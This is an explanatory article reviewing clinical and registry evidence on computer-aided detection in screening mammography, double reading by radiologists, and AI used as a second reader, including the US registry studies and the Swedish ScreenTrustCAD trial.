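The best-known early clinical study of CAD is Freer and Ulissey's *Screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2001), from a community breast centre in Texas. CancerNetwork covered the results when Freer presented them to the Radiological Society of North America.

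| 12,860 women | Before the marks | After the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 41 | 49 |
| Recall rate | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| Early-stage share of cancers | 73% | 78% |
| Positive predictive value of biopsy | 38% | 38% |

The CAD marks led radiologists to find eight more cancers, an increase of 19.5%. All eight were probably at an early stage, since the early-stage share rose from 73% (30 of 41) to 78% (38 of 49). Eight is a small number, so allowing for chance alone, the true increase could be anywhere from about 8% to 38%.

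After seeing the marks, the radiologists in Texas recalled about 150 more women and found one extra cancer for every 19 of them, much the same as the one in 20 among their original recalls. A reader who simply became more willing to recall women should find far fewer cancers per extra recall. In the 10,000-woman example, moving from the strict threshold to the middle one added about 70 false recalls for each extra cancer. The radiologists therefore seem to have gained useful information, although part of it may have come from looking at each mammogram twice. Having them look again without the marks would have measured the effect of the second look.

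### Why a sequential study cannot show a loss

Because radiologists in a sequential study may only add recalls after seeing the CAD marks, the study can show that CAD increases the number of cancers found or has no effect on it, but not that CAD reduces it.

It also treats the first reading as unaided, although a radiologist who knows that marks will follow may search less thoroughly, as novices did in the laboratory, or put off a doubtful decision. The reader in the 10,000-woman example, who found 48 of 60 cancers with or without CAD, might produce these results:

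| | Marked cancers (45) | Unmarked cancers (15) | All (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading without CAD | 42 | 6 | 48 |
| First reading, with marks to follow | 39 | 4 | 43 |
| After the marks | 44 | 4 | 48 |

A sequential study would record only the last two rows and report that CAD raised the number of cancers detected by 12%, when the true gain is zero. The study's data would not reveal the error, because the first row requires readings by a radiologist who knows that no CAD marks will follow, and a sequential study has none.

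Poorer first readings would account for the whole Texas result only if fully unaided readings would have found all 8 of the cancers that the first readings missed, which were 16% of the 49 cancers. No laboratory result shows that radiologists' first readings deteriorate that much. A smaller deterioration would still make the 19.5% figure too high.

A study by Tchou and colleagues (2010), summarised by Masud and colleagues, suggests that CAD marks seldom change a decision. Five radiologists interpreted 267 mammograms and then reviewed the marks, which added an average of 23 seconds per case. They changed their conclusions in only five cases (2%), but these changes raised the number of recalls by 11%.

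### Before and after CAD arrived in a clinic

Researchers can avoid relying on the first reading by comparing a clinic's results before and after it installs CAD. If radiologists search less carefully once they have the software, the later results will include the findings they miss as a result. David Gur and colleagues (2004) made this comparison for 24 radiologists in an academic practice. Alberdi and colleagues cite their study as evidence that CAD had a negligible effect.

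| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms | 56,432 | 59,139 |
| Recall rate | 11.39% | 11.40% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 3.49 | 3.55 |

The detection rate rose by 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from an 11% fall to a 19% rise. Among the seven radiologists who read the most mammograms, it fell by 3.2%, which was also well within the range of chance. Even with over 115,000 mammograms, the result is compatible with a 10% gain, as is the Texas result. But it does not support the claim that CAD finds a fifth more cancers in ordinary practice.

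Before-and-after studies have their own weakness, because the number of cancers among the women screened can change between the two periods, for example if fewer of them are attending for the first time.

The detection rate can also fail to reflect a lasting improvement. Suppose that 10,000 women attend every year and 48 new cancers become detectable between screens. Radiologists with a sensitivity of 80% find 48 of the 60 cancers present each year and miss 12, which are still there the next year. If CAD raises their sensitivity to 90%, they find 54 in the first year and miss six. The next year there are 54 cancers to find, and they find 49. By the third year they are back to 48. Women still benefit, because radiologists find more of the cancers a year earlier, but the detection rate is the same as before CAD. This simple model assumes that none of the missed cancers causes symptoms between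 screens.

Diagnostic Imaging described such a pattern among some long-time users of CAD, whose detection rates surged and then returned to the old level. The model is a favourable explanation for this pattern, but it would also appear if radiologists paid close attention to the marks at first and later stopped. In the model, detection over the first two years would be about 7% higher than before, an increase too small for Gur and colleagues to distinguish from chance.

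### One reader with CAD or two readers without it

Matthew Gromet compared CAD with double reading at Charlotte Radiology in North Carolina, which replaced its second readers with CAD in 2003. His study covered 231,221 screening mammograms from 2001 to 2005. The same nine radiologists were the first readers in the double-reading group and the single readers in the CAD group. Yee (2008) reports the results in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*.

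| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| After the second reader | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| Single reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

Gromet concluded that CAD made a single reader more sensitive with only a small increase in recalls. The study's strengths included keeping the same readers, clinics and type of equipment. The radiologists were also used to the software, having read an average of about 13,200 mammograms with it.

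The rise in sensitivity of 9 percentage points is still hard to reconcile with a rise in detection of only 2%. Much of the discrepancy may come from how the study counted misses. Yee's figures imply that the first readers found about 463 cancers and the second readers another 38, which count as misses by the first readers. With CAD, there was no second reader to reveal such misses, so a cancer that the radiologist overlooked would count as a miss only if it was diagnosed during follow-up.

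If none of the 38 cancers would have been found in time without a second reader, the first readers' sensitivity, measured the same way as for CAD, would have been 463 of 531, or 87%. CAD's advantage would then shrink from 9 points to 3. Some of the 38 would probably have caused symptoms, so a fair estimate of the advantage is between 3 and 9 points. Detection rates do not depend on how researchers count misses, and chance could easily explain the differences in them, including the difference between CAD and double reading.

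### What the reviews found

Lehman and colleagues describe a 2008 meta-analysis by Taylor and Potts, *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, which pooled ten studies of CAD. Radiologists using CAD recalled significantly more women but did not find significantly more cancers. There may still have been a small gain in detection, but it would be much harder to establish than a change in recalls because cancers are much rarer.

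Other reviewers were more favourable. Meredith Noble of the ECRI Institute, a non-profit that evaluates medical technology, told the Spokane Journal of Business that CAD catches some cancers a single radiologist would miss (*Software for mammography could help find more cancer*). Her review also warned of more false positives. Masud and colleagues cite a later review in which most studies found that single readers using CAD had higher sensitivity but also recalled more patients.

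Part of the disagreement comes from combining different study designs. Sequential studies compare two decisions on the same mammogram and can only show added detections, while before-and-after studies compare different women and can also show fewer detections. Including more sequential studies will therefore make CAD look better, even if every radiologist uses it in the same way. It would also narrow the margin of error around the average without removing this bias.

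### The case for CAD

Defenders of CAD could point to cancers that radiologists had missed and then found because of a CAD mark. Stamatia Destounis reported some of the most persuasive cases, because two radiologists had already read the mammograms. According to CancerNetwork, the two readers found 85 of 116 visible cancers and missed 31. Six of those were then found because of CAD marks, which left 25 missed. The readers may have searched less carefully because they knew CAD would follow, but that is a less likely explanation when two people have missed the same cancer. Destounis nevertheless concluded that two doctors were better than one doctor with CAD.

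Levman (2013) argued that some clinical studies compared sensitivity inappropriately between groups read with and without CAD, which could understate its benefit. This can happen, for example, because cancers that nobody finds are not counted as misses. Suppose that radiologists without CAD find 48 of 60 cancers, and that 8 of the other 12 come to light during follow-up. Their measured sensitivity is 48 of 56, or 86%, although the true figure is 80%. If CAD then helps them find the four hidden cancers, both true and measured sensitivity are 52 of 60, or 87%. Sensitivity has risen by 7 percentage points but appears to have risen by only 1. The detection rate would still rise from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, so this argument cannot explain why Gur and colleagues found almost no change in detection.

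Another defence was that radiologists used CAD wrongly. A specialist quoted by Worthy (2010) called it "seductive, but wrong" for a doctor to look for fewer calcifications because the software is looking for them, and blamed any problems on "the misuse of CAD". If many radiologists skipped or rushed the unaided reading, poor results in clinics would not show that CAD fails when used as instructed. But if radiologists commonly depart from the instructions under time pressure, the resulting errors are part of the performance a clinic can expect from CAD, and preventing them would require better training or a different way of showing the marks.

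The FDA's current rules require evidence that CAD software improves readers' performance "when used in accordance with the instructions for use", according to Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*. This test is stricter than counting marks on old mammograms, because the software passes only if readers act on its marks. A manufacturer can still meet it with readers who follow the instructions more faithfully than radiologists in a busy clinic do.

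## Registry studies of CAD in American mammography

Records of ordinary screening show how radiologists perform with CAD when nobody checks whether they follow the instructions. But a clinic's own records do not show most of the cancers its radiologists miss, because the women may be diagnosed at another hospital.

### Linking mammograms to cancer registries

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium links mammography records to state or regional registries that collect cancer diagnoses from the whole population. The mammography records contain the radiologist's assessment and details such as the woman's age, breast density and time since her last examination. With a year of follow-up, researchers can count missed cancers as well as detected ones among hundreds of thousands of women. Unlike a sequential study, this analysis could reveal that CAD reduced detection.

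The linked records do not include the CAD marks, so researchers cannot tell whether the software had marked a missed cancer or whether a radiologist recalled a woman because of a mark. They can observe only CAD's net effect. Facilities also were not randomly assigned to use CAD. Those that bought it may have had different patients and radiologists from those that did not, and researchers can adjust only for recorded differences.

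### More recalls and biopsies, but no more cancers

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published the first large study of this kind in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women, taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado. Seven of the facilities started using CAD during those years, all with R2's ImageChecker. Ridley (2007) reported the main results for these seven in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*.

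| Seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Women with cancer | 438 | 156 |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The fall in specificity and the 19.7% rise in biopsies were far too large to be due to chance. The rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant. With only 156 cancers in the CAD period, true sensitivity could have been anywhere from 77% to 89%, so CAD might have raised it substantially or lowered it slightly. The detection rate barely changed, partly because cancer was a little less common among the women screened with CAD.

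Assuming the rise in sensitivity was real, Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. In Freer and Ulissey's earlier sequential study in Texas, there were 19 extra recalls per additional cancer.

Ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, made up 37.4% of the cancers found with CAD, up from 28.1% before. According to Diagnostic Imaging, detection of in-situ cancer rose by 34%, while detection of invasive cancer fell by 12%. CAD could plausibly cause such a shift, since in-situ cancer often appears as calcifications, which the software marks well. But the evidence for a shift is weak. Radiologists found about 131 cancers with CAD, of which 49 were in situ, compared with the 37 expected at the old share. The change in share was barely significant (p = 0.049), and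 neither detection rate changed significantly by itself.

### Less accurate or only more lenient?

The most damaging result was a lower AUC with CAD (0.871) than without it (0.919). Fenton and colleagues concluded that CAD was associated with reduced accuracy, which would mean that radiologists had become worse at telling cancer from harmless tissue, as well as more likely to recall patients.

The results from the seven facilities do not show this. Assuming normal curves of equal width, as in the earlier examples, the sensitivity of 80.4% and specificity of 90.2% before CAD give a d′ of 2.15. If the radiologists had only lowered their recall threshold until specificity fell to 87.2%, as it did with CAD, their sensitivity would have risen to 84.4%. With CAD, sensitivity rose to 84.0% and d′ was 2.13, almost exactly the result that a lower threshold would have produced without the software.

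The AUC came from a different comparison, in which Fenton and colleagues used a statistical model to compare readings with CAD against all readings without it, most of them from the 36 facilities that never had CAD. The model adjusted for characteristics of the patients, radiologists and facilities. Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, told Diagnostic Imaging that this pooling was the most controversial part of the study and that the resulting curve "looks incorrect to me". The curve may still be correct, since the model used the full scale of radiologists' assessments and more information than one pair of percentages. But two AUCs so far apart would normally come with a large difference in d′, and d′ hardly changed at the facilities that adopted CAD.

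The extra false recalls are therefore much better established than the loss of discrimination. The result is still poor for CAD, because these radiologists could have achieved it without CAD.

### Criticisms and replies

Many radiologists rejected the study, pointing out that only 7% of the mammograms had been read with CAD, and that the facilities with CAD had less experienced radiologists and lower-risk patients than those without it. These differences weaken the pooled comparison, but they cannot easily explain the change at the seven facilities that adopted CAD, where patients and radiologists were similar before and after.

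Regression to the mean is a more plausible alternative explanation for that change, though it probably does not explain all of it. The seven facilities started with a lower recall rate than the facilities without CAD (10.1% against 11.2%), so some increase was likely anyway. But their rate rose to 13.2%, well above the other group's average.

Ferris Hall, who wrote the journal's accompanying editorial, suggested that radiologists might have needed time to adjust to CAD, as a column in Diagnostic Imaging noted. Fenton replied in Ridley's article that the facilities had used CAD for 18 months on average, and that a learning curve that long would itself be important. Excluding each facility's first three months did not substantially change the results, and he found no sign that CAD's effects faded with time. His answer is fair for the period studied, but no facility had used CAD for more than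 25 months.

Other critics objected to how the study treated in-situ cancer. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in the same article that most in-situ cancers found by mammography would become invasive, so finding more of them was a benefit. Andy Smith of Hologic, the company that owned R2, made a similar point. Fenton answered that many in-situ cancers may grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman, and that regular screening might catch others early enough without CAD. One year of follow-up could not settle this, because it depends on what would have happened to the treated cancers without treatment.

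The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2007) stressed that the lower accuracy came from more false positives, not fewer detected cancers. It added that the study could not show how many cancers radiologists would have missed without CAD. That is true of individual cancers, but if CAD had helped radiologists find many more cancers overall, the detection rate should still have risen, at least at first.

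The dispute was partly about what the study should measure. Carl D'Orsi, a co-author, told Diagnostic Imaging that some radiologists were reportedly looking at the CAD marks first instead of last. Fenton thought earlier studies with better results might have captured ideal use, whereas his showed how radiologists in the community used CAD.

### Larger studies of film mammograms

Fenton and colleagues calculated that reliably measuring CAD's effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. Yee (2011) reports in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* that their next study was meant to answer the objection that the first had covered few facilities soon after they adopted CAD.

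*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) analysed more than 1.6 million film mammograms of 684,956 women in seven states from 1998 to 2006. Of the 90 facilities, 25 had adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 1,013 of the women with cancer had been screened with CAD, over six times as many as in the first study.

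Specificity at the facilities that adopted CAD fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Sensitivity did not change. The drop in specificity means about 50 extra false recalls per 10,000 women, compared with about 300 in the 2007 study, which had a much smaller sample. The two studies overlap in time and probably share some data, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation of the first.

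Critics again called the data outdated. Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, told Yee in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* that CAD had improved so much since the data were collected that he found it hard to believe the average radiologist would not benefit. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh took the results as a warning that radiologists might be growing complacent. She suspected they no longer followed up subtle masses and asymmetries as they should, even though CAD marks these less reliably than calcifications.

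In a 2011 lecture reported by AuntMinnie (2011), Nishikawa argued that most studies of CAD were invalid and that nobody should expect it to raise the detection rate. At best, he said, it would help users find cancers at an earlier stage. In the earlier model of repeated screening, too, a lasting rise in sensitivity raised the detection rate for only a year or two. But his argument applies less well to sensitivity, which should stay higher for as long as radiologists miss fewer cancers.

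Fenton's third study, *Short-term outcomes of screening mammography using computer-aided detection* (2013), directly examined cancer stage among women aged 67 to 89 in Medicare. During the study, use of CAD rose from 3.6% to 60.5% of screening mammograms. The odds of an in-situ diagnosis were 17% higher with CAD (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%), while invasive cancer was equally common with and without it. With CAD, slightly more of the invasive cancers were early-stage. Yee, in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, gives odds ratios of 1.06 for stage I and 0.92 for stages II to IV.

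This is the most favourable of the registry results, because it would be expected if CAD brought some diagnoses forward, but it would also be expected if facilities that bought CAD had better equipment or more regular attenders. The drawbacks were clearer. The ASCO Post reports that, among women without cancer, CAD was associated with 19% more diagnostic imaging and 10% more biopsies. The benefit of finding more in-situ cancers is most doubtful at these ages, because a woman in her eighties is more likely than a younger woman to die of something else before a slow-growing cancer causes harm.

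### Digital mammograms and the 107 radiologists

By 2015 the objection about film could be tested. Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms of 323,973 women, taken between 2003 and 2009 and read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. The radiologists used CAD for 495,818 of the mammograms. Cancer registries recorded 3,159 diagnoses among the women.

Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4% respectively. Neither difference was significant, and the false-recall problem of the 2007 study did not recur. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without CAD. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD, a stricter test of the learning-curve argument than Fenton's three months, made no difference to any measure.

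The detection rate for in-situ cancer was again higher with CAD, at 1.2 per 1,000 compared with 0.9, but sensitivity was no better. Both can be true because in-situ cancer rarely causes symptoms, so a case that the radiologist misses will seldom appear in a cancer registry within the year. Measured sensitivity will therefore be high whether or not radiologists find most of these cancers, and it was above 93% in both groups.

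The most worrying result came from the 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD removes fixed differences in skill between radiologists. They found 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it. After adjustment for the women's age, ethnicity and time since their last mammogram, the odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). CAD roughly halved the odds of finding a cancer, from about nine found for each one missed to about five.

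The confidence interval is very wide. From a sensitivity of 89.6%, an odds ratio of 0.29 would mean a fall to about 71%, and one of 0.97 a fall to just over 89%. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in these as in all the unaided mammograms, the radiologists saw about 226 cancers and missed about 24. They would have missed 38 at the sensitivity measured with CAD, so the apparent fall in sensitivity depends on about 14 cancers.

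Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis, and the upper limit of 0.97 leaves little margin for chance.

### What else could lower sensitivity?

The second reason for caution is confounding, in which some other difference between the groups produces the apparent effect. The 107 radiologists often worked at some sites with CAD and at others without it. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD controlled for skill, but the patients, equipment and colleagues still differed between sites. This comparison also did not adjust for the year of the examination, even though CAD spread quickly over the period. Lehman and colleagues add that radiologists may have chosen to use CAD for more difficult mammograms, which would make the software look harmful even if it had no effect.

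In the full study, 73% of women in the CAD group had had a mammogram about a year earlier, compared with 58% in the other group. Frequent screening lowers measured sensitivity because radiologists have already found the most visible cancers at the previous examination. In the 2007 study, sensitivity was 77% for women who returned after about a year and 88% for those who returned after about two. Even if CAD had no effect, these rates would produce a sensitivity gap of nearly two percentage points between the groups in the 2015 study, about as large as the gap Lehman and colleagues found.

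They did adjust for the time since the last mammogram, and the odds ratio for all radiologists was still 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.10), so screening interval is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Breast density is harder to rule out, because dense tissue hides cancers and density was missing from 40% of the records without CAD but only 14% of those with it.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that the true loss of sensitivity is smaller than 6 points. In the experiment by Taplin and colleagues, radiologists' overall sensitivity was only about one point lower with CAD. Both results are consistent with a small true loss that chance or confounding inflated to 6 points.

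### False recalls in one study, misses in another

The registry studies agree that CAD brought no measurable gain in sensitivity, but they disagree about what it cost.

| | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, seven facilities | 90.2% | 87.2% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 2011, 25 facilities | 91.9% | 91.4% | no change | no change |
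| 2015, all radiologists | 91.4% | 91.6% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| 2015, 107 radiologists | 89.6% | 90.7% | 89.6% | 83.3% |

Among 10,000 women with 60 cancers, the first row means about 300 more false recalls and perhaps two more cancers found. The last row means about 110 fewer false recalls and four more cancers missed.

A lower recall threshold explains the first row, as the calculation of d′ showed, but a higher threshold does not explain the last row. If the 107 radiologists had only raised their threshold, the change that increased specificity from 89.6% to 90.7% would have lowered sensitivity by about one point instead of six. If the result is real, most of the drop in sensitivity must come from poorer discrimination, for instance because the radiologists searched less carefully or were reassured when CAD left no mark.

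Radiologists may also have learned to ignore the marks, nearly all of which were false. Even in the Texas study, which reported a large benefit, the radiologists rejected 97.4% of marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. Lehman and colleagues cite a large experiment with digital mammograms in which CAD had no effect on radiologists' interpretations. Growing indifference to the marks would explain why the extra false recalls declined from study to study. But neither Fenton's first study nor Lehman's found that the effect of CAD changed as users gained experience, so better software or different facilities could be the reason instead.

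A radiologist who simply ignored the marks would read as if she had no software, so she would not miss more cancers. To do worse, she would have to ignore the marks while still relying on the software, for example by hurrying over areas where she expects it to catch any calcifications. Lehman told AJMC that radiologists reading with CAD may be "overly dependent on the technology", and Fenton had suggested in 2007 that CAD might lead radiologists to find some cancers and miss others that it had not marked. Experiments support this mechanism, but registry data cannot confirm it without a record of the marks.

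### Fear of being sued

A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a mark has ignored a warning, which could look bad in court. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI system had flagged the abnormality, about 73% sided with the patient in the bleed case and 79% in the cancer case. When the AI had also missed it, the figures were 50% and 64%.

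If radiologists expect such verdicts, they are legally safer recalling a woman when the software marks a spot they are unsure about. That would produce extra false recalls like those reported in 2007. The same verdicts make it less risky to clear an unmarked examination, because if a cancer is missed, the software's failure to mark it partly excuses the radiologist. Fear of liability could therefore also lead to missed cancers.

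But the experiment measured jurors' opinions rather than radiologists' behaviour, and it concerned a modern AI system rather than one that marks most normal examinations. Liability alone also cannot explain why false recalls rose at Fenton's seven facilities but not among Lehman's radiologists, who faced much the same threat of lawsuits.

### Losing the skill to work unaided

Doctors who use software for a long time might also perform worse without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell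 from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could have caused part or all of the fall. Colonoscopy also differs from reading mammograms because the doctor has to steer the camera and decide where to look during the examination. The registry data show no sign of such a loss in mammography. Lehman's 107 radiologists, most of whom used CAD for the great majority of their readings, found 89.6% of cancers without it, slightly more than the 87.3% for all unaided readings.

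### What happened to payment and use

Hall correctly predicted in his 2007 editorial that the first study would not end the use of CAD. The ASCO Post reports that use among Medicare patients had reached 79.7% by 2009. When Lehman's results appeared in 2015, NEJM Journal Watch reported that CAD was used in over 90% of American mammograms.

Lehman and colleagues argued that insurers should stop paying extra for CAD. Fenton agreed, writing that "we should question whether society should continue to pay for CAD use" (quoted in Imaging Technology News, 2015). According to The ASCO Post, using CAD for every screening mammogram would cost Medicare more than $67 million a year, or about 7% on top of what it already spent on screening mammography.

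Separate payment for CAD ended in 2017, when American billing codes for mammography began to cover it as part of the examination. A clinic now earns the same whether or not it uses the software. Radiologists kept using it. By then most clinics had already bought the software, and running it on another digital image cost them little. Several years later, *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* still described CAD as part of most American screening readings, and described extra insurance payments for the AI tools that followed as highly unlikely.

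## How second readers behave in double reading

American radiologists usually read screening mammograms alone, with software as the only second check. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, most organised European programmes use another person as the second check, and examinations that either reader finds suspicious usually go to consensus or arbitration. A reader who flags an examination therefore cannot always decide alone to recall the woman.

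### What a second reader adds

*Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) cites studies in which double reading found 4% to 14% more cancers than single reading, and a meta-analysis that put the gain at 10%. A later Dutch study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, covered 99,013 digital mammograms, and the readers did not see each other's decisions. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found another 82 cancers, a gain of 13%, which is within the range of the earlier studies. About one in seven of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in five of the first readers' recalls.

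Double reading seems to have produced a similar gain in Norway. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women screened between 2006 and 2017. In 697 (23%) of the 3,024 cancers found, only one of the two readers had flagged the examination. If the second reader flagged half of these, double reading found 13% more cancers than the first reader would have found alone. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) reports a much lower share in London, where the readers had disagreed about 57 of 670 cancers (8.5%).

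### Seeing the first reader's decision

Programmes differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. The second reader can see it at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) compared the two arrangements in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, using the records of 1.1 million women from 43 English centres. For 34% of the women, the computer system hid the first reader's decision from the second, which is called blinding.

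When the first reader recommended recall for a woman attending her first screen, the second reader also recommended recall 74.7% of the time if she could see the first reader's decision and 69.8% of the time if she could not. When the first reader had found nothing, the second reader recommended recall 2.3% of the time, whether or not she could see that decision. Second readers apparently deferred to the first reader only when the first reader had recommended recall.

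Deference of this kind leads to false recalls rather than missed cancers. English centres send every disagreement to arbitration, but many recall a woman directly if both readers recommend it. At those centres, a second reader who goes along with a doubtful recall removes the chance that an arbitrator will reject it. The final recall rate was 4.16% without blinding and 3.96% with it. Sensitivity, counting interval cancers over three years, was almost the same (82.6% and 82.4%).

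Blinding may not have caused the whole difference in recalls. First readers also recommended slightly fewer recalls when the second reader was blind to their decisions, although they could not have been copying anyone. First readers may have been more careful when a colleague would see their decision, or the centres that used blinding may have had different readers or patients. But the result was similar within six centres that used both arrangements.

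Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch study in which sensitivity was 83% when second readers were blinded to the first reader's decision and 76% when they were not. False recalls were also higher with blinding, at 2.6% of women compared with 2.2%. The programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, so copying a colleague's recall could not change the outcome. If blinding caused the difference, the most direct explanation is that second readers recalled fewer women after seeing an all-clear. The much larger English sample showed no such effect, so it is unclear how often a colleague's all-clear leads a second reader to miss a cancer.

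### Do readers relax because a colleague is also reading?

A reader could also search less carefully simply because she knows that someone else will examine the same images. Comparing blinded with unblinded reading cannot detect this effect, because blinded readers also know that the images are read twice.

The English records give no sign that second readers try less hard than first readers. When they did not know the first reader's decision, second readers flagged 5% more of the cancers eventually found and recommended 7% fewer recalls. But Cooper and colleagues suspect that senior staff read second more often, and *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* reports that second readers in a Danish programme were more experienced and more accurate than first readers. Greater skill could hide some loss of effort, and both readers might relax equally. To measure complacency,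 researchers would have to compare the same people reading as one of a pair and reading alone, preferably with eye tracking.

### A disputed mammogram

The next risk comes after both readers have finished. In Norway's screening programme, each reader scores each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). Suppose one radiologist notices a faint asymmetry in a woman's left breast and scores it 2 (probably benign), while the other scores both breasts 1. Any score of 2 or more sends the examination to consensus, where two radiologists look at it together and consult a third if they cannot agree.

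Suppose one of two readers flags an asymmetry that appears in only one view, and something similar is visible on the woman's mammogram from two years before. The radiologists reviewing the disagreement also know that most disputed findings are harmless. In the data from Martiniussen and colleagues, only about one in 50 examinations flagged by a single reader led to a cancer diagnosis at that screen. The radiologists dismiss the finding, and the programme records a negative result. If the woman finds a lump there 14 months later and it proves to be cancer, it is an interval cancer, even though one reader had flagged it at screening.

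The panel's decision may have been reasonable. Norwegian panels recalled 19,780 women and dismissed 30,242. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised the recall rate from 4.1% to 10.3%.

### How many cancers panels dismiss

Martiniussen and colleagues counted 911 interval cancers, of which 117 (12.8%) occurred in women a panel had dismissed. Another 277 dismissed women had a cancer detected at the next screen, two years later. Together, the two groups account for 1.3% of the dismissals.

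Some of these cancers were unrelated to the findings dismissed at consensus. If the 30,242 dismissed women had developed interval cancers at the same rate as women whom neither reader had flagged, about 51 would have had one, less than half the actual number. The excess is a rough estimate of how many interval cancers had already aroused suspicion at screening. The delay in diagnosis probably mattered for some of these women. Interval cancers that followed a dismissal had a median diameter of 20 mm, compared with 13 mm for invasive cancers found at screening.

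In the British audit *Does arbitration work?*, Williams, Deane and colleagues (2021) followed up 829 disputed examinations that arbitrators had returned to routine screening. At the next screen, 11 of the women (1.3%) had a cancer in the breast that had been in dispute. This count leaves out interval cancers.

Panels find many cancers that one reader missed. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) describes a panel that recalled 312 of 815 women and found 40 cancers. A service in Coventry recalled a smaller share, 27% of 5,635 disputed cases, and found 128 cancers, according to *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011).

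### AI as one of the two readers

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested replacing one reader with AI. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report the results for 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI program assessed every examination without seeing each other's decisions. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it, now with access to the AI's scores and marks, and decided whether to recall the woman.

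Because all flagged examinations went to the panel, Dembrower and colleagues could work out what different pairs of readers would have found among the same women:

| Readers | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

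Replacing the second radiologist with AI increased the number of cancers found by 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, while the second radiologist flagged 8 that the first radiologist and the AI missed. The panel discussed 21% more examinations but recalled 4% fewer women.

This paired design removes the differences between groups of women that made the American registry studies hard to interpret. But it cannot show which pair of readers would leave fewer interval cancers, because all three readers assessed every woman. It also does not exactly reproduce ordinary double reading, because the panel could see the AI's output even when discussing a case that a radiologist had flagged.

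### What panels did with the AI's flags

According to the table, adding AI to the two radiologists sent another 1,898 examinations to the panel. The panel recalled 87 of these women (4.6%), and 19 of the 87 had cancer (22%). In *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, Murphy reports figures from a follow-up study for examinations that only one radiologist had flagged. The panel recalled 14.2% of these women, but only 3.4% of those recalled had cancer.

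The panel was therefore three times as likely to act on a lone radiologist's suspicion as on the AI's, although the AI was more often right. Even counting the dismissed cases, about 1% of the examinations flagged only by AI led to a cancer diagnosis, twice the share for those flagged by one radiologist. The panel had reason to be cautious, because two radiologists had already cleared every examination that only the AI had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues think that knowing this made the panel more likely to dismiss those cases. The figures do not show how many more cancers the panel would have found by recalling more of these women, since it presumably chose the most suspicious cases first.

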